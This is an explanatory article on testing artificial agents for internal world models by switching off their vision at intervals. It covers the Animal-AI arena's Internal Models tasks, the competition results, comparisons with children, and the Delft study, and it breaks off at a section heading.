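# Testing for an internal world model by switching off an agent's vision at intervals

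## What a dark interval can show about an agent

In a lights-out test, an experimenter cuts off an artificial agent's visual input for set periods while its task continues, and watches whether the agent still acts well. The agent is a program or robot that acts in some environment. Each unbroken run of time steps without visual input is a dark interval. For example, an agent might be moving through a simulated maze towards food when its camera image turns black halfway down a corridor and stays black for the next twenty steps. The original version of the test runs in the Animal-AI arena, a simulated enclosure for trying AI systems on tasks from animal psychology. Many of its controls come from older work with rats in radial-arm mazes, which have a central platform and identical arms with food at their ends.

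An agent that responds only to the current image has nothing to respond to when its vision is off. If an agent still acts competently in the dark, something else must be guiding it. That could be a world model, meaning internal machinery that represents the state of the environment and predicts how it changes, including under the agent's own actions. It could also be something much simpler, such as a habit of walking straight ahead. Interpreting a lights-out test is mostly a matter of telling these explanations apart.

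### The loop and its terms

Researchers usually describe an agent and its environment as a loop. At time t the environment is in a state s, which includes everything relevant about it, such as the walls, the food and the agent's own position. The agent receives an observation o, which is usually partial, as when a camera shows one corridor of a maze. The agent then takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the action. The agent may receive a reward r, a number that scores its progress, and then receives the next observation. The history h is the record of all observations and actions so far. A policy is the rule that uses this history to choose the next action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it as a mapping from the history to a probability distribution over actions, π(a | h).

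A reactive policy chooses its action using only the latest entry in that record, the current observation, so it has the form π(a | o). Theorists also call such policies memoryless, as in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021). Memory here means anything from earlier in the history that still affects what the agent does next. A recurrent network has memory because it carries an internal state from one time step to the next. A controller that uses the last two camera frames instead of one also has memory.

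"World model" is harder to pin down. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, found no consensus on what the term means, and distinguished a sense centred on understanding the present situation from one centred on predicting what comes next. The definition that suits a dark test best comes from a survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*. For them a world model takes an interaction history and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions, and "predicts how task-relevant aspects of the environment may evolve". In symbols, leaving out predicted rewards, it supplies

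p(z at steps t+1 to t+H | h, a at steps t to t+H−1),

where H is how far ahead the prediction reaches and z is whatever the model keeps track of. That can be pixels, but it can equally be object positions or a compressed code that nobody could turn back into a picture. A purely reactive policy with no identifiable predictive mechanism falls outside the definition. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) has a one-line version: given a state and an action, a world model predicts the next state, whereas an agent selects actions. The two jobs are separate, so an agent could contain a good world model and make no use of it.

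In the dark, it matters whether an agent can predict as well as represent. An agent may have a perfect record of the maze, including its own position, when its vision is switched off. If it cannot update that record, the record will be wrong after a single step.

A plan is a sequence of several actions, or a goal and a route, that an agent settles on before carrying it out. Under open-loop control, an agent carries out several actions without using new observations, whereas under closed-loop control it uses each new observation. Open-loop control is common in current robots. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, action chunking, in which a policy predicts a sequence of actions, often from only the last one or two camera frames, and executes the first part of the sequence before using a new observation. Some leading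 systems move this way for half a second to a second at a time, effectively without vision.

### What a reactive policy does in the dark

At every step of a dark interval, the agent receives the same blank observation b, which may be a black image or no image at all. A reactive policy therefore draws every action from the same distribution, π(a | b). If the policy is random, its actions can differ from step to step, but their probabilities cannot change during the interval. The agent keeps no record that it has already taken four steps or already turned.

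A small example shows how severe this is. An agent is walking down a corridor when the lights go out. To reach the food it needs four steps forward, one left turn and three more steps forward: eight actions, in that order, all in the dark. Let p be the probability that its policy assigns to "forward" when the observation is blank. Probability spent on anything except "forward" and "left" is wasted, so the best policy gives "left" the remaining 1 − p. The draws are independent, which makes the probability of the whole route p^7 × (1 − p). The derivative, 7p^6 − 8p^7, is zero at p = 7/8, and there the success probability is

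(7/8)^7 × 1/8 ≈ 0.049, or about 4.9%.

No reactive policy can beat that figure, and only a policy tuned to this route can reach it. A policy that chooses forward, left and right with equal probability completes the route once in 6,561 attempts on average. A deterministic policy, which always takes the same action for the same observation, never completes it, because the route requires two different actions. Repeating the last action from before the dark interval also fails every time, because the agent was walking forward and so walks forward eight times.

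For any fixed route, the best constant distribution gives each action a probability equal to its share of the route's steps, and the probability of success is the product of these probabilities over all the steps. In a straight corridor the product is 1, because always moving forward succeeds every time, so the corridor can't show whether the agent has a world model.

Successes can also happen by chance. In twenty attempts at the eight-action route, the tuned policy has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so a single success is no evidence against it. Its chance of succeeding four or more times is only about 1.5%.

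The 4.9% also depends on how strict the task is. If the agent has twelve steps instead of eight, and walking into the end wall leaves it where it is, it can turn late without penalty, and the best constant distribution succeeds in about 20% of attempts.

The more serious condition is that the whole observation must be blank, and often only the image is. In the Animal-AI arena, switching the lights off turns the image black, but the agent still senses its own speed (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019, *The Animal-AI Environment*). A reactive policy can therefore drive forward while the agent is moving and start turning once a wall has stopped it. This rule needs no memory and would get an agent round some corners. A reactive policy could also use touch, a robot's joint sensors, or a countdown clock if the agent receives one.

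If a policy takes the last k frames as input, some of them are still lit at the start of the dark interval, so the argument applies only from the kth dark step on, when the input becomes constant. Action chunking can delay that point further. A robot that has just computed a second of movement can execute it with the camera off exactly as it would with the camera on, so a short dark interval might not affect it.

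Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) closed that loophole in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*. They tested two robot policies, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, on 18 simulated kitchen tasks. They reran each scene that a policy had solved with its cameras working, and permanently cut the cameras after 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the policy had needed. At the cut, they discarded any queued actions and made the policy choose new ones. Without any vision, the policies kept between 0% and 8.9% of their successes on pick-and-place tasks.

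That is roughly what one would expect of policies that use little or nothing beyond their current input. It doesn't clearly demonstrate this, because the robots still had their joint sensors and the written instruction, and a policy never trained on missing images may fail for that reason alone. On the other tasks, which include closing doors and turning off a stove, the policies kept more, up to 25.4% when vision was cut late. A door that is already half closed may need only a continued push, so the higher figure is weak evidence of memory.

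### Five explanations of success

If an agent gets through dark intervals at a rate well above chance, there are at least five possible explanations, ranging from simple to sophisticated.

The simplest way for an agent to get through a dark interval is to react to every black image in the same way, on a route that happens to suit that reaction. The next simplest is to repeat its last action, which requires remembering only that action and works well on long straight stretches.

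A stored action sequence is a list of moves that the agent runs through regardless of what happens. It may be a habit learned in training or a plan computed from the last lit image. Such sequences can score well. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute, which searched for good sequences of button presses in Atari games and then replayed them, in effect ignoring the screen. The games were deterministic, so the same presses always led to the same result. In Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a neural network that played from the screen. The experimenters then gave the game a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the one the player had just chosen. The Brute's average fell to 308 and DQN's to 3,123.

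Under the same disturbance, a stored sequence would still work in the eight-action maze with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. Repeating the previous action causes an error only where the action should change, which happens twice, going into the left turn and coming out of it.

An agent can keep following a learned sequence of actions even when it can see. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that a robot policy that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing still reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on air after the bottle was removed, even though its cameras were working. The ability to act without vision for a while isn't evidence of a good memory either. Zeng and colleagues found that long open-loop runs help mainly because policies see too little of the past to imitate human demonstrators. When the policies had a long enough history, they worked best by looking again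 at every step, or nearly every step.

Path integration is keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. An agent that remembers where the food was, and integrates its path, can head for the food without seeing it. The formal version is one half of the standard method for estimating a hidden state, which Zhu sets out. The agent holds a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. In the prediction step it shifts that belief according to the action it has just taken:

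p(new state | history, action) = sum over old states of p(new state | old state, action) × p(old state | history).

In the update step, the agent corrects its belief against the new observation. A completely blank observation is equally likely in every state, so in the dark the update step leaves the belief unchanged. The prediction step then runs alone, and errors accumulate. If the length of each movement is off by an independent random amount, the typical error in position grows with the square root of the number of movements.

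The richest explanation is that the agent internally predicts the results of several possible actions, including ones it never takes, and uses those predictions to choose among them. Such an agent is using a world model in Wang and colleagues' sense.

Ordinary success on a familiar maze fits all five explanations, but their predictions differ when the experimenter changes something. In the table, the agent sees a new maze with the lights on before the dark interval begins, and "moves the agent" means shifting it to another spot during that interval.

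| Explanation | The maze is new | The experimenter moves the agent | The world changes in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant response | Succeeds at the chance rate for that route | Same mix of actions from the new spot | Same mix of actions |
| Repeating the last action | Succeeds only if the rest of the route is straight | Keeps going from the new spot | Keeps going, into a new wall if there is one |
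| Stored action sequence | Fails if the sequence is a habit from training; may succeed if it comes from the last lit image | Runs the same sequence and misses by the size of the move | Finishes the sequence regardless |
| Path integration towards a remembered place | Succeeds if the agent saw where the food was and the way is open | Corrects course if it senses the move, otherwise misses by the size of the move | Goes to the remembered place, whether or not the food is still there |
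| Internal prediction used to choose actions | Succeeds if the agent saw enough of the layout | Corrects course if it senses the move, and may infer the move from an unexpected bump | Allows for changes it could foresee; misses the rest at first |

Some of these manipulations rule out fewer explanations than they seem to. Moving the agent distinguishes a stored sequence from path integration only if the agent can sense the move, for instance through its speed sensor. If the experimenter just resets the agent's coordinates, both explanations predict that it will miss by the same distance and in the same direction. Using a new maze rules out habits from training, but not a sequence computed just before vision was switched off.

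Changes in the world need similar care. If a wall appears in the dark without warning, no agent could have predicted it, and internal prediction can at most help the agent react sensibly after bumping into it. A foreseeable change, such as the movement of a ball of food that is already rolling when vision is switched off, is a better test. An agent that relies only on path integration will go to where it last saw the ball, while one that predicts the ball's motion will go to where the ball will be. Even that result could have a simpler explanation if the agent had met many balls rolling the same way in training.

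### Why ruling out a reactive policy is not enough

Success well above the chance rate, with the whole observation blank, rules out a reactive policy. It doesn't rule out any policy with memory, and a tiny amount of memory can be enough. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes a problem with two states that look exactly alike, so the agent is in effect always blind. In one state, action A earns a reward R and moves the agent to the other state, where A loses R and action B earns R and moves it back. A policy that always picks the same action earns R at most once and loses R on every step after that. Choosing between A and B at random with equal probability averages zero. Alternating between them loses R at most once and then earns R on every step. An agent needs only one bit of memory to alternate,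 and it beats every reactive policy without representing the two states or predicting anything.

Path integration is the hard case because the prediction step above contains a small model of where the agent will be after a given action. Whether that counts as a world model is partly a matter of taste. An agent that adds up the speeds it senses needs no model of what its actions do. An agent that works only from its own commands must have learned how far "forward" moves it. That is a prediction, but only about one quantity and only for the action it has just taken. The agent may have no information about what doors, balls or other agents will do. Most people who care about the question would not want to stretch the term "world model" this far, and a lights-out result that path integration can explain should not count as evidence for anything richer.

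There is a theoretical route from good behaviour to a world model, but it starts from breadth. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that pursue goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and that succeed at every such goal with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best achievable probability. From the choices of such an agent one can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities, with an error for each probability P of at most

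√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 1/2, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11. By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that nothing useful about the transitions can be recovered from agents that pursue only immediate goals. Their proof assumed an agent that sees the full state and never randomises. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, which brings the result closer to the case of an agent in a maze with the lights off.

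Reaching the food along one dark route is success at one goal, so the theorem does not apply. Where it does apply, it establishes that the policy encodes the information in a world model, but it does not establish whether the agent runs that model forward while it acts.

Plans also need separate evidence, because a plan and a world model can each exist without the other. A memorised sequence of actions is a plan in the plain sense, because it is settled before the agent carries it out, but it requires no prediction. An agent with an excellent world model might work out each step as it comes, without planning ahead, whether or not it can see. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They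 studied an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and already behaved as if it planned, playing better when it had extra time to compute. Other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, so the researchers looked for plans inside the network.

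## The original test in the Animal-AI arena

The lights-out test began in 2019 as the Internal Models category of the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition held in the Animal-AI environment. Beyret and colleagues released the environment and announced the competition that year. The lights go off in this category, while in most of the other tests the agent can see throughout.

### The arena

The arena is a floor of 40 × 40 units enclosed by four walls. It runs on the game engine Unity, which simulates gravity, friction and collisions. The agent is a sphere one unit across. At each time step it can push itself forwards, backwards or not at all, and also turn 6° left, 6° right or not at all, which makes nine possible actions. A quarter turn takes 15 steps. The agent has momentum, so it coasts a little after it stops pushing.

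The agent has a first-person view of the arena, usually a colour image with a resolution between 4 × 4 and 512 × 512 pixels. The current version of the environment, which Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, offers raycasts as an alternative. Raycasts are imaginary lines that fan out in front of the agent, and for each line the agent receives the type of object it hits and the distance to that object. This version can also give the agent its exact position as well as its speed, and both readings stay on in the dark.

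Food is represented by coloured spheres. A green sphere gives the agent a reward equal to the sphere's diameter, from 1 to 5, and ends the episode (one run of the task). Yellow spheres also give a reward, but the episode normally continues until the agent has collected them all. Red spheres and red patches of floor reduce the agent's reward and end the episode. The agent also receives a small penalty at every step, which adds up to 1 over a full-length episode.

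Each task has a pass mark, a total reward that the agent must exceed. In *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) say they generally set this mark so that an agent passes if it collects as much food as possible within the time limit.

### Switching the lights off

During a lights-out period, the environment sets every pixel or raycast reading to zero. A human player sees a black screen. Everything else carries on as before, so a rolling ball keeps rolling.

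Experimenters set the lighting schedule in the text file that describes the arena. This example, in the 2019 syntax, sets up a simple detour:

```
!ArenaConfig
arenas:
  0: !Arena
    t: 250
    blackouts: [40, 70]
    items:
    - !Item
      name: Agent
      positions:
      - !Vector3 {x: 20, y: 0, z: 4}
      rotations: [0]
    - !Item
      name: WallTransparent
      positions:
      - !Vector3 {x: 20, y: 0, z: 18}
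      rotations: [0]
      sizes:
      - !Vector3 {x: 14, y: 4, z: 1}
    - !Item
      name: GoodGoal
      positions:
      - !Vector3 {x: 20, y: 0, z: 32}
      sizes:
      - !Vector3 {x: 3, y: 3, z: 3}
```

The episode lasts at most 250 steps. The agent starts near one side of the arena and faces food, a green sphere, on the far side, with a transparent wall 14 units wide between them. It can see the food from the start but has to walk around the wall to reach it. The numbers after "blackouts" are the steps at which the lights switch, so here they go off at step 40 and come back on at step 70.

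Beyret and colleagues give the example [5, 10, 15, 20, 25], which alternates five steps of light with five of darkness until step 25. The lights switch on or off at each listed step, so a list with an odd number of entries leaves them off from the last entry to the end of the episode. Their example allows 600 steps, and by this rule the arena would be dark from step 25 onwards. A list with a single positive number, such as [40], switches the lights off at step 40 for the rest of the episode. A negative number repeats the switch at a fixed interval, so [-20] turns the lights on or off every 20 steps until the episode ends.

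The agent's turning speed limits how much it can do in a short dark interval. In five steps it can turn at most 30°, and in 20 steps at most 120°.

### The Internal Models tasks

The full set of tests, the Animal-AI Testbed, has 300 tasks, each in three slightly different versions, which makes 900 configurations. Ninety of these make up the Internal Models category, which later papers call Internal Modelling or Level 7. Most add a lighting schedule to a task from an earlier level, so that the lights either go on and off at regular intervals or go off after a certain time. The earlier levels involve collecting food in an open arena, choosing between rewards, getting around obstacles, avoiding red zones, and working out where hidden food must be.

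The designers fixed each layout in advance, and after that only the physics, the agent's actions and the lighting schedule affect what happens. This rules out some useful manipulations, such as moving the agent during a dark interval.

Crosby and colleagues intended the category to test whether agents can "build accurate predictive models". Overlapping teams described it differently in other papers. Beyret and colleagues described it in terms of remembering the layout well enough to navigate in the dark. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* that it tests whether an agent responds to the pixels step by step or carries out broader action plans. Passing one of these tasks does not show whether an agent used prediction, memory or planning.

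The agent may not have used any of them, because a reactive policy can pass some of the tasks. When the lights alternate between on and off, a reactive agent can stand still while the image is black and carry on when the lights return.

For example, suppose a task takes 100 steps in the light and the lights switch every 20 steps. Ignoring momentum, an agent that waits whenever it is dark needs five lit periods, with four dark ones between them, and reaches the food at step 180. If the episode allows 250 steps, the 80 steps of waiting reduce its reward by 80/250 = 0.32, while the food is worth between 1 and 5. Whether the agent passes depends on whether the pass mark allows for that loss. Waiting doesn't work if the lights go off for good, but by then the agent may have reached the food or be rolling straight towards it.

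### The 2019 competition

Sixty teams spent four months training agents for the competition. They could build any practice arenas they liked, but the organisers kept the test configurations secret and told each team only how many tests its agent had passed. The secrecy prevented agents from memorising a sequence of moves for a particular test.

The organisers hand-coded a simple agent as a baseline. It adds up the pixel colours on the left and right sides of its image, and steers towards the colours of food and away from those of punishments. When the image is black, both sums are zero and the agent has no colours to steer by. Nothing in its published description suggests that it has a memory. It still passed 26 of the 90 Internal Models configurations (28.9%). The best score in the category was 52 of the 90 (57.8%). The entries that beat the baseline over the whole testbed averaged 40.5%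 in this category.

The table compares this with some of the other eleven categories. All figures are percentages of configurations passed.

| Category | Colour-steering baseline | Average of entries that beat it overall | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-mazes | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Introductory tasks | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Internal Models | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |
| Radial mazes | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
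| Detours | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |

Only Y-mazes and the introductory tasks had a higher best score than Internal Models, which is odd for a category that was supposed to require predictive models. The object permanence tasks also require an agent to keep track of something it can't see, because the food disappears behind an obstacle, and the best score there was 25.6%. The most likely explanation is that many of the dark tasks were easy. Beyret and colleagues described most of them as simple, and the baseline's 26 passes also support this explanation.

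The gap of 28.9 percentage points between the baseline and the best entry is probably real, but less certain than it looks. The 90 configurations are 30 tasks in three versions each, not 90 independent trials. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of about 7 points for the difference, but this rises to about 12 points if an agent always passes or fails all three versions of a task together. The best entry's score is also biased upwards because it was picked as the highest of many.

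The overall winner was Trrrrr, an agent by Denys Makoviichuk. It learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that changes a policy in small steps to make rewarding actions more likely. Its convolutional network, a standard type for processing images, fed into an LSTM, a common type of recurrent layer. Makoviichuk trained the agent in hand-designed arenas, studied its behaviour on a separate set of tests, and adjusted the arenas, the algorithm and the rewards in response. For instance, he gave it a small reward for moving upwards, which made it seek out ramps.

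The LSTM could allow Trrrrr to remember where the food was, or just what it was doing, when the lights went out. Crosby and colleagues mention no component for predicting future observations, although a recurrent network such as an LSTM can learn to make some predictions without one. We can't tell from Trrrrr's pass rate whether its LSTM learned to do this.

### Children in the dark

Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues turned 40 of the tasks, four from each of the testbed's ten levels, into an online game for children aged 6 to 10. The children watched a two-minute video and practised before playing the game, steering with the arrow keys. They had twice as long as the AI agents for each task. After excluding children and agents that did badly on the simplest level, the researchers compared 52 children with 30 competition entries.

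As a group, the children did better than the agents on the four dark tasks. When every child is paired with every agent, the agent has the higher score in 303 of the 1,560 pairs (19.4%), counting a tie as half. The agents were much further behind at getting around obstacles in the light. On the Static Obstacles level, where nothing goes dark, the figure was 3.3%.

In the dark, the two best agents compared well with the children. Trrrrr was at the 74th percentile of the children's scores, and ironbar, the competition's runner-up, was at the 62nd. Over all 40 tasks, both were only at the 22nd percentile. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues suggest that the agents may have had an advantage in the dark because they received their speed directly as data, while the children had to read it from a display under time pressure.

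The two agents, ironbar and Trrrrr, each passed three of the four dark tasks. Both got around a small red zone and collected three pieces of yellow food. Only ironbar got around a large red zone, and only Trrrrr passed a test of delayed gratification, in which food rolls down a ramp and the agent does best by not taking the first piece it can get.

The children and agents also attempted a similar delayed-gratification task in the testbed with the lights on. There ironbar succeeded and Trrrrr did badly, the reverse of their results in the dark. Luck or some other difference between the two tasks is a more likely explanation than darkness helping Trrrrr and hurting ironbar. A single pair of tasks that don't quite match is not enough to measure the effect of darkness.

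### Later agents

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues ran four more agents on all 900 configurations. One acted at random and one followed hand-written rules. The other two, PPO and Dreamer-v3, each trained for 25 million steps on 64 × 64 images. Dreamer-v3 has a built-in world model and trains its policy on that model's predictions.

The researchers trained PPO and Dreamer-v3 on tasks from the testbed itself. They started with one version of each food-retrieval task and added one level at a time until the training set covered all ten levels. Both agents therefore practised on 30 of the 90 dark configurations before the test, whereas the competition entrants had seen none of them.

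Despite this, Dreamer-v3 did not stand out. It did better than the random agent on Internal Models, but the rule-following agent was the one competitive with Trrrrr and ironbar. PPO performed at or near chance on most levels. Over the whole testbed, Dreamer-v3 would have placed 25th out of 64 in the competition, and the rule-following agent 27th.

The rule-following agent sends out 45 rays across the 60° in front of it and uses them to steer towards food. For another experiment in the same paper, the researchers built a version that repeats its previous action whenever the rays detect nothing. The rays never detect anything in the dark. If the agent on the testbed used the same rule, it would have kept repeating the action it was taking when the lights went out, which may be enough on easy tasks.

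An agent that often fails to collect food with the lights on will also fail with them off, however well it predicts, so Dreamer-v3's result doesn't show that its world model was useless in the dark. Training also matters a great deal. Trrrrr, which won the competition, used a customised form of PPO and 70 million training steps, while the PPO agent here did no better than chance.

Beyret and colleagues had already shown how much the choice of training arenas can matter. They trained two PPO agents with identical settings, one in small mazes with a regular layout and the other among randomly placed walls. On new regular mazes, the maze-trained agent succeeded 99% of the time and the other 64%. On circular mazes, which neither had seen, their success rates were 41% and 39%.

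Voudouris, Slater and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates each level's difficulty after allowing for who or what was playing. It measures difficulty in odds, the number of passes divided by the number of failures. The odds of passing an Internal Models task were 1.06 times the odds of passing a basic food-retrieval task, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60). The same ratio ranged from 0.56 to 1.38 for the five levels that supplied the dark tasks, and was 0.30 for object permanence.

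By this measure, the dark tasks were about as hard as ordinary tasks with the lights on. The comparison is rough, because the designers may have chosen easier tasks for the dark versions. Even so, it is further evidence that agents could often pass tasks in this category with little or no prediction.

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, also tested language models on the testbed. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same 40 tasks as the children, with three attempts at each. The models received an image and replied with a short script, such as an instruction to turn 90° and go forward 10 units. They passed some tasks on the first two levels and a few on Levels 5, 6 and 8. The researchers mention no successes on the dark level. The models did not outperform the top ten competition entries on any level.

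Dark intervals work differently in this set-up because the models receive no new image until a script has finished. They are already acting without vision while it runs, so a dark interval changes what they see only if the lights are off when the script ends and the environment produces the next image. The models also keep the earlier images and replies from the episode, so they can refer back to how the arena looked in the light.

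Failures are also hard to interpret. Mecattaf and colleagues note that the models often lined up with the food almost correctly and then narrowly missed it, which is a problem of control rather than of memory or prediction. Their scores appear to be the most recent published for language models on the testbed, but they are two years old. Current models are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to how they would do.

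### Scoring against the same tasks in the light

An agent's pass rate in the dark depends both on how good it is at the task and on how well it copes without vision. To separate the two, an experimenter needs the agent's results on the same tasks with the lights on. In the Animal-AI arena, the experimenter can get these by deleting the "blackouts" line and running the file again. The file should specify the position, size and rotation of every object, because the environment chooses random values for many of the properties that it leaves out. Otherwise the layout may differ between the two runs.

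The experimenter also needs a baseline agent with no world model, to find out which dark tasks can be solved without one. The colour-steering agent was that baseline in the competition. An agent that stands still in the dark, or repeats its last action, would be just as easy to write and might be harder to beat.

The following numbers are invented. Each agent attempts 100 tasks twice, once with the lights on throughout and once with dark intervals. The baseline steers by colour in the light and stands still in the dark.

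| Agent (invented results) | Passed in the light | Passed in the dark | Light minus dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Baseline | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Agent A | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Agent B | 55 | 50 | 5 |

Agents A and B have the same score in the dark, but A loses 40 passes when the lights go off and B loses only 5. A small loss isn't impressive in itself, because the random agent, which never uses its vision, loses nothing.

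The baseline passed 30 tasks in the dark without any memory, so success on those tasks is no evidence that A or B has a world model. It is better to compare the agents on only the other 70. If A passes 62 of these in the light and 22 of those 62 in the dark, it keeps 35% of its successes. If B passes 27 in the light and 24 of those 27 in the dark, it keeps 89%. B would be less capable than A when it can see, but the better candidate for having something internal that guides it when it can't. Jiang and colleagues likewise counted only scenes that a robot policy had already solved with vision.

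Small losses can be due to chance. Suppose that B's five lost passes are the only tasks on which its two results differ. If darkness made no difference to B, each of those five tasks would have been equally likely to go the other way, with a pass in the dark and a failure in the light. The probability that all five go in the same direction is

2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625, or about 6%.

So it isn't clear that darkness hurt B at all, though it clearly hurt A, which had 40 losses and no gains. It helps to run each task several times in both conditions, because an agent can behave differently on the same task. Mecattaf and colleagues ran three trials of every task after finding that the language models' replies varied even at temperature 0, a setting meant to minimise randomness.

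The environment also reports the agent's position at each time step. Experimenters should save these positions so they can tell an agent that kept moving sensibly in the dark from one that stood still until the lights came back on, even if both passed.

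## Choosing the maze and the length of darkness

A dark interval is informative only if the agent has to make a decision during it. A decision is a point where the agent must change what it is doing and the right change depends on something it can no longer see. The interval's length and timing and the shape of the maze all affect whether a decision falls in the dark.

### Fitting a decision into the dark

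The Animal-AI agent turns 6° per step, so a right-angle turn takes 15 steps and it can complete only a third of one in a five-step dark interval. Suppose the lights alternate every five steps and the agent starts to turn at the beginning of a lit period. It turns 30° in the light, 30° in the dark and the last 30° in the light, so repeating its last action is correct throughout the dark interval. If the turn should have ended just as the lights went off, repeating the last action makes the agent overshoot by 30°, which it can correct once the lights come back on.

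For longer intervals, the result depends on where they fall on the route. If we ignore momentum, a route might consist of 30 steps forward, 15 steps turning left and 30 more steps forward. The right action then changes twice, at the start and the end of the turn. The counts in the table include every possible starting point for a dark interval after the first step.

| Length of dark interval | Possible starting points | No change of action in the dark | One change | Both changes |
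|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 70 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 steps | 65 | 45 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 steps | 55 | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| 30 steps | 45 | 0 | 30 | 15 |

If the experimenter places a five-step interval of darkness at random, an agent that repeats its last action makes no error six times in seven. An interval must last at least 16 steps to include both changes of action, because it has to cover the 15 steps of turning and the first step forward afterwards.

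These figures apply only if the agent chooses a new action at every step, and some agents don't. In *Learning Successor Features with Distributed Hebbian Temporal Memory* (2023), the experimenters repeated each of the Animal-AI agent's choices three times, so each choice to turn rotated it 18°. A right-angle turn took five choices, and a five-step interval would have covered fewer than two choices. Experimenters should therefore count the agent's choices rather than the environment's steps.

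Some changes of action require little decision. In an L-shaped corridor there is only one way to go, and an agent that senses its own speed can turn when it hits the wall. A junction is a better test if the correct branch varies from maze to maze and the agent can see which one is correct only before its vision is switched off.

A matched control can show whether an agent fails because it lacks specific information or because the interruption itself disrupts it. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) describes a robot policy that receives a video of its recent past. In one task, the robot had to remember which cover hid a red block. The policy chose the wrong cover when the experimenters blanked the part of the video that showed someone covering the block, but its choice did not change when they blanked an irrelevant part. A lights-out test can include a similar control by running some dark intervals of the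 same length on a straight stretch. If the agent fails there too, the darkness itself is disrupting it, and its failures at junctions are weak evidence about memory or prediction.

### The Delft study

*Lights out* (2023), from Delft University of Technology, is the most direct study of how the maze and the length of darkness affect an agent. Ordonez, Tromp and colleagues wanted agents that would keep working if, for example, a light bulb failed. Although they were not trying to detect world models, they varied most of the things that matter for such a test.

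Their agent learns values. The value of a situation is the total reward that the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The agent's network has two main parts. An encoder g turns the observed state s into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. A recurrent network f takes the hidden state and an action a, and outputs the next hidden state:

h₀ = g(s), and then hₖ₊₁ = f(hₖ, aₖ).

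Two other parts of the network estimate the reward r and the value v from each hidden state. In the light, the agent encodes a new observation at every step. In the dark, it starts from the last hidden state and uses f to update it after each action.

To train the network, the researchers took sequences of N steps from the agent's past experience. They encoded only the first state of each sequence, applied f once for each recorded action, and compared the estimated value after every step with a target computed from the state the agent had actually reached. The value part of this n-step loss is

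sum over n from 1 to N of ( v(hₙ) − y(sₜ₊ₙ) )²,

where y is the target. It is the best total, over all possible next actions, of the predicted reward and the discounted value that follows. A second part penalises errors in the predicted rewards. The loss is small if the network's estimates after n steps without an observation match those it would make if it could see. N is therefore the longest blind stretch for which the network receives direct training.

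The agents moved one square at a time through two grid mazes. They received +1 for reaching the goal, −0.01 for an ordinary step and −0.02 for walking into a wall. In the tests, the researchers masked certain squares, and an agent on a masked square received no observation.

The shortest route through the first maze took 34 steps and passed through an open room, a zigzag path and a series of forks. When masks covered parts of all three, agents trained with N below 4 did not reach the goal in time. All agents trained with N from 4 to 12 reached it at some point, but only those with N = 7 took close to the minimum number of steps. Their longest blind stretch took at least eight steps, one more than they had trained for.

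Ordonez and colleagues also masked each part separately. To reach their best performance, agents needed N = 3 on the forks, N = 4 in the room and N = 9 on the zigzag. The zigzag requires frequent changes of direction, and recordings showed that blind agents sometimes got stuck repeating their last action. The forks may have been easier because the correct branch was always the same. These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they come from the shortest episodes each agent achieved.

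The second maze was one long zigzag with a shortest route of 40 steps. The researchers masked the first square of the route, then the first two, and so on until an agent could no longer finish within 150 steps. Some agents with N between 4 and 10 finished with the entire route masked, a blind stretch at least four times as long as any in their training. Agents with N above 16 could cross almost no masked squares, but this doesn't measure how well they navigate blind, because agents with N above 10 were already failing with no mask.

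The researchers trained only three networks for each setting, and the results varied widely between them. A training method that fails half the time would still succeed with all three networks in one case in eight. The exact values of N are therefore uncertain, but some agents could clearly travel much further blind than they had trained for.

### Did the Delft agents have a world model?

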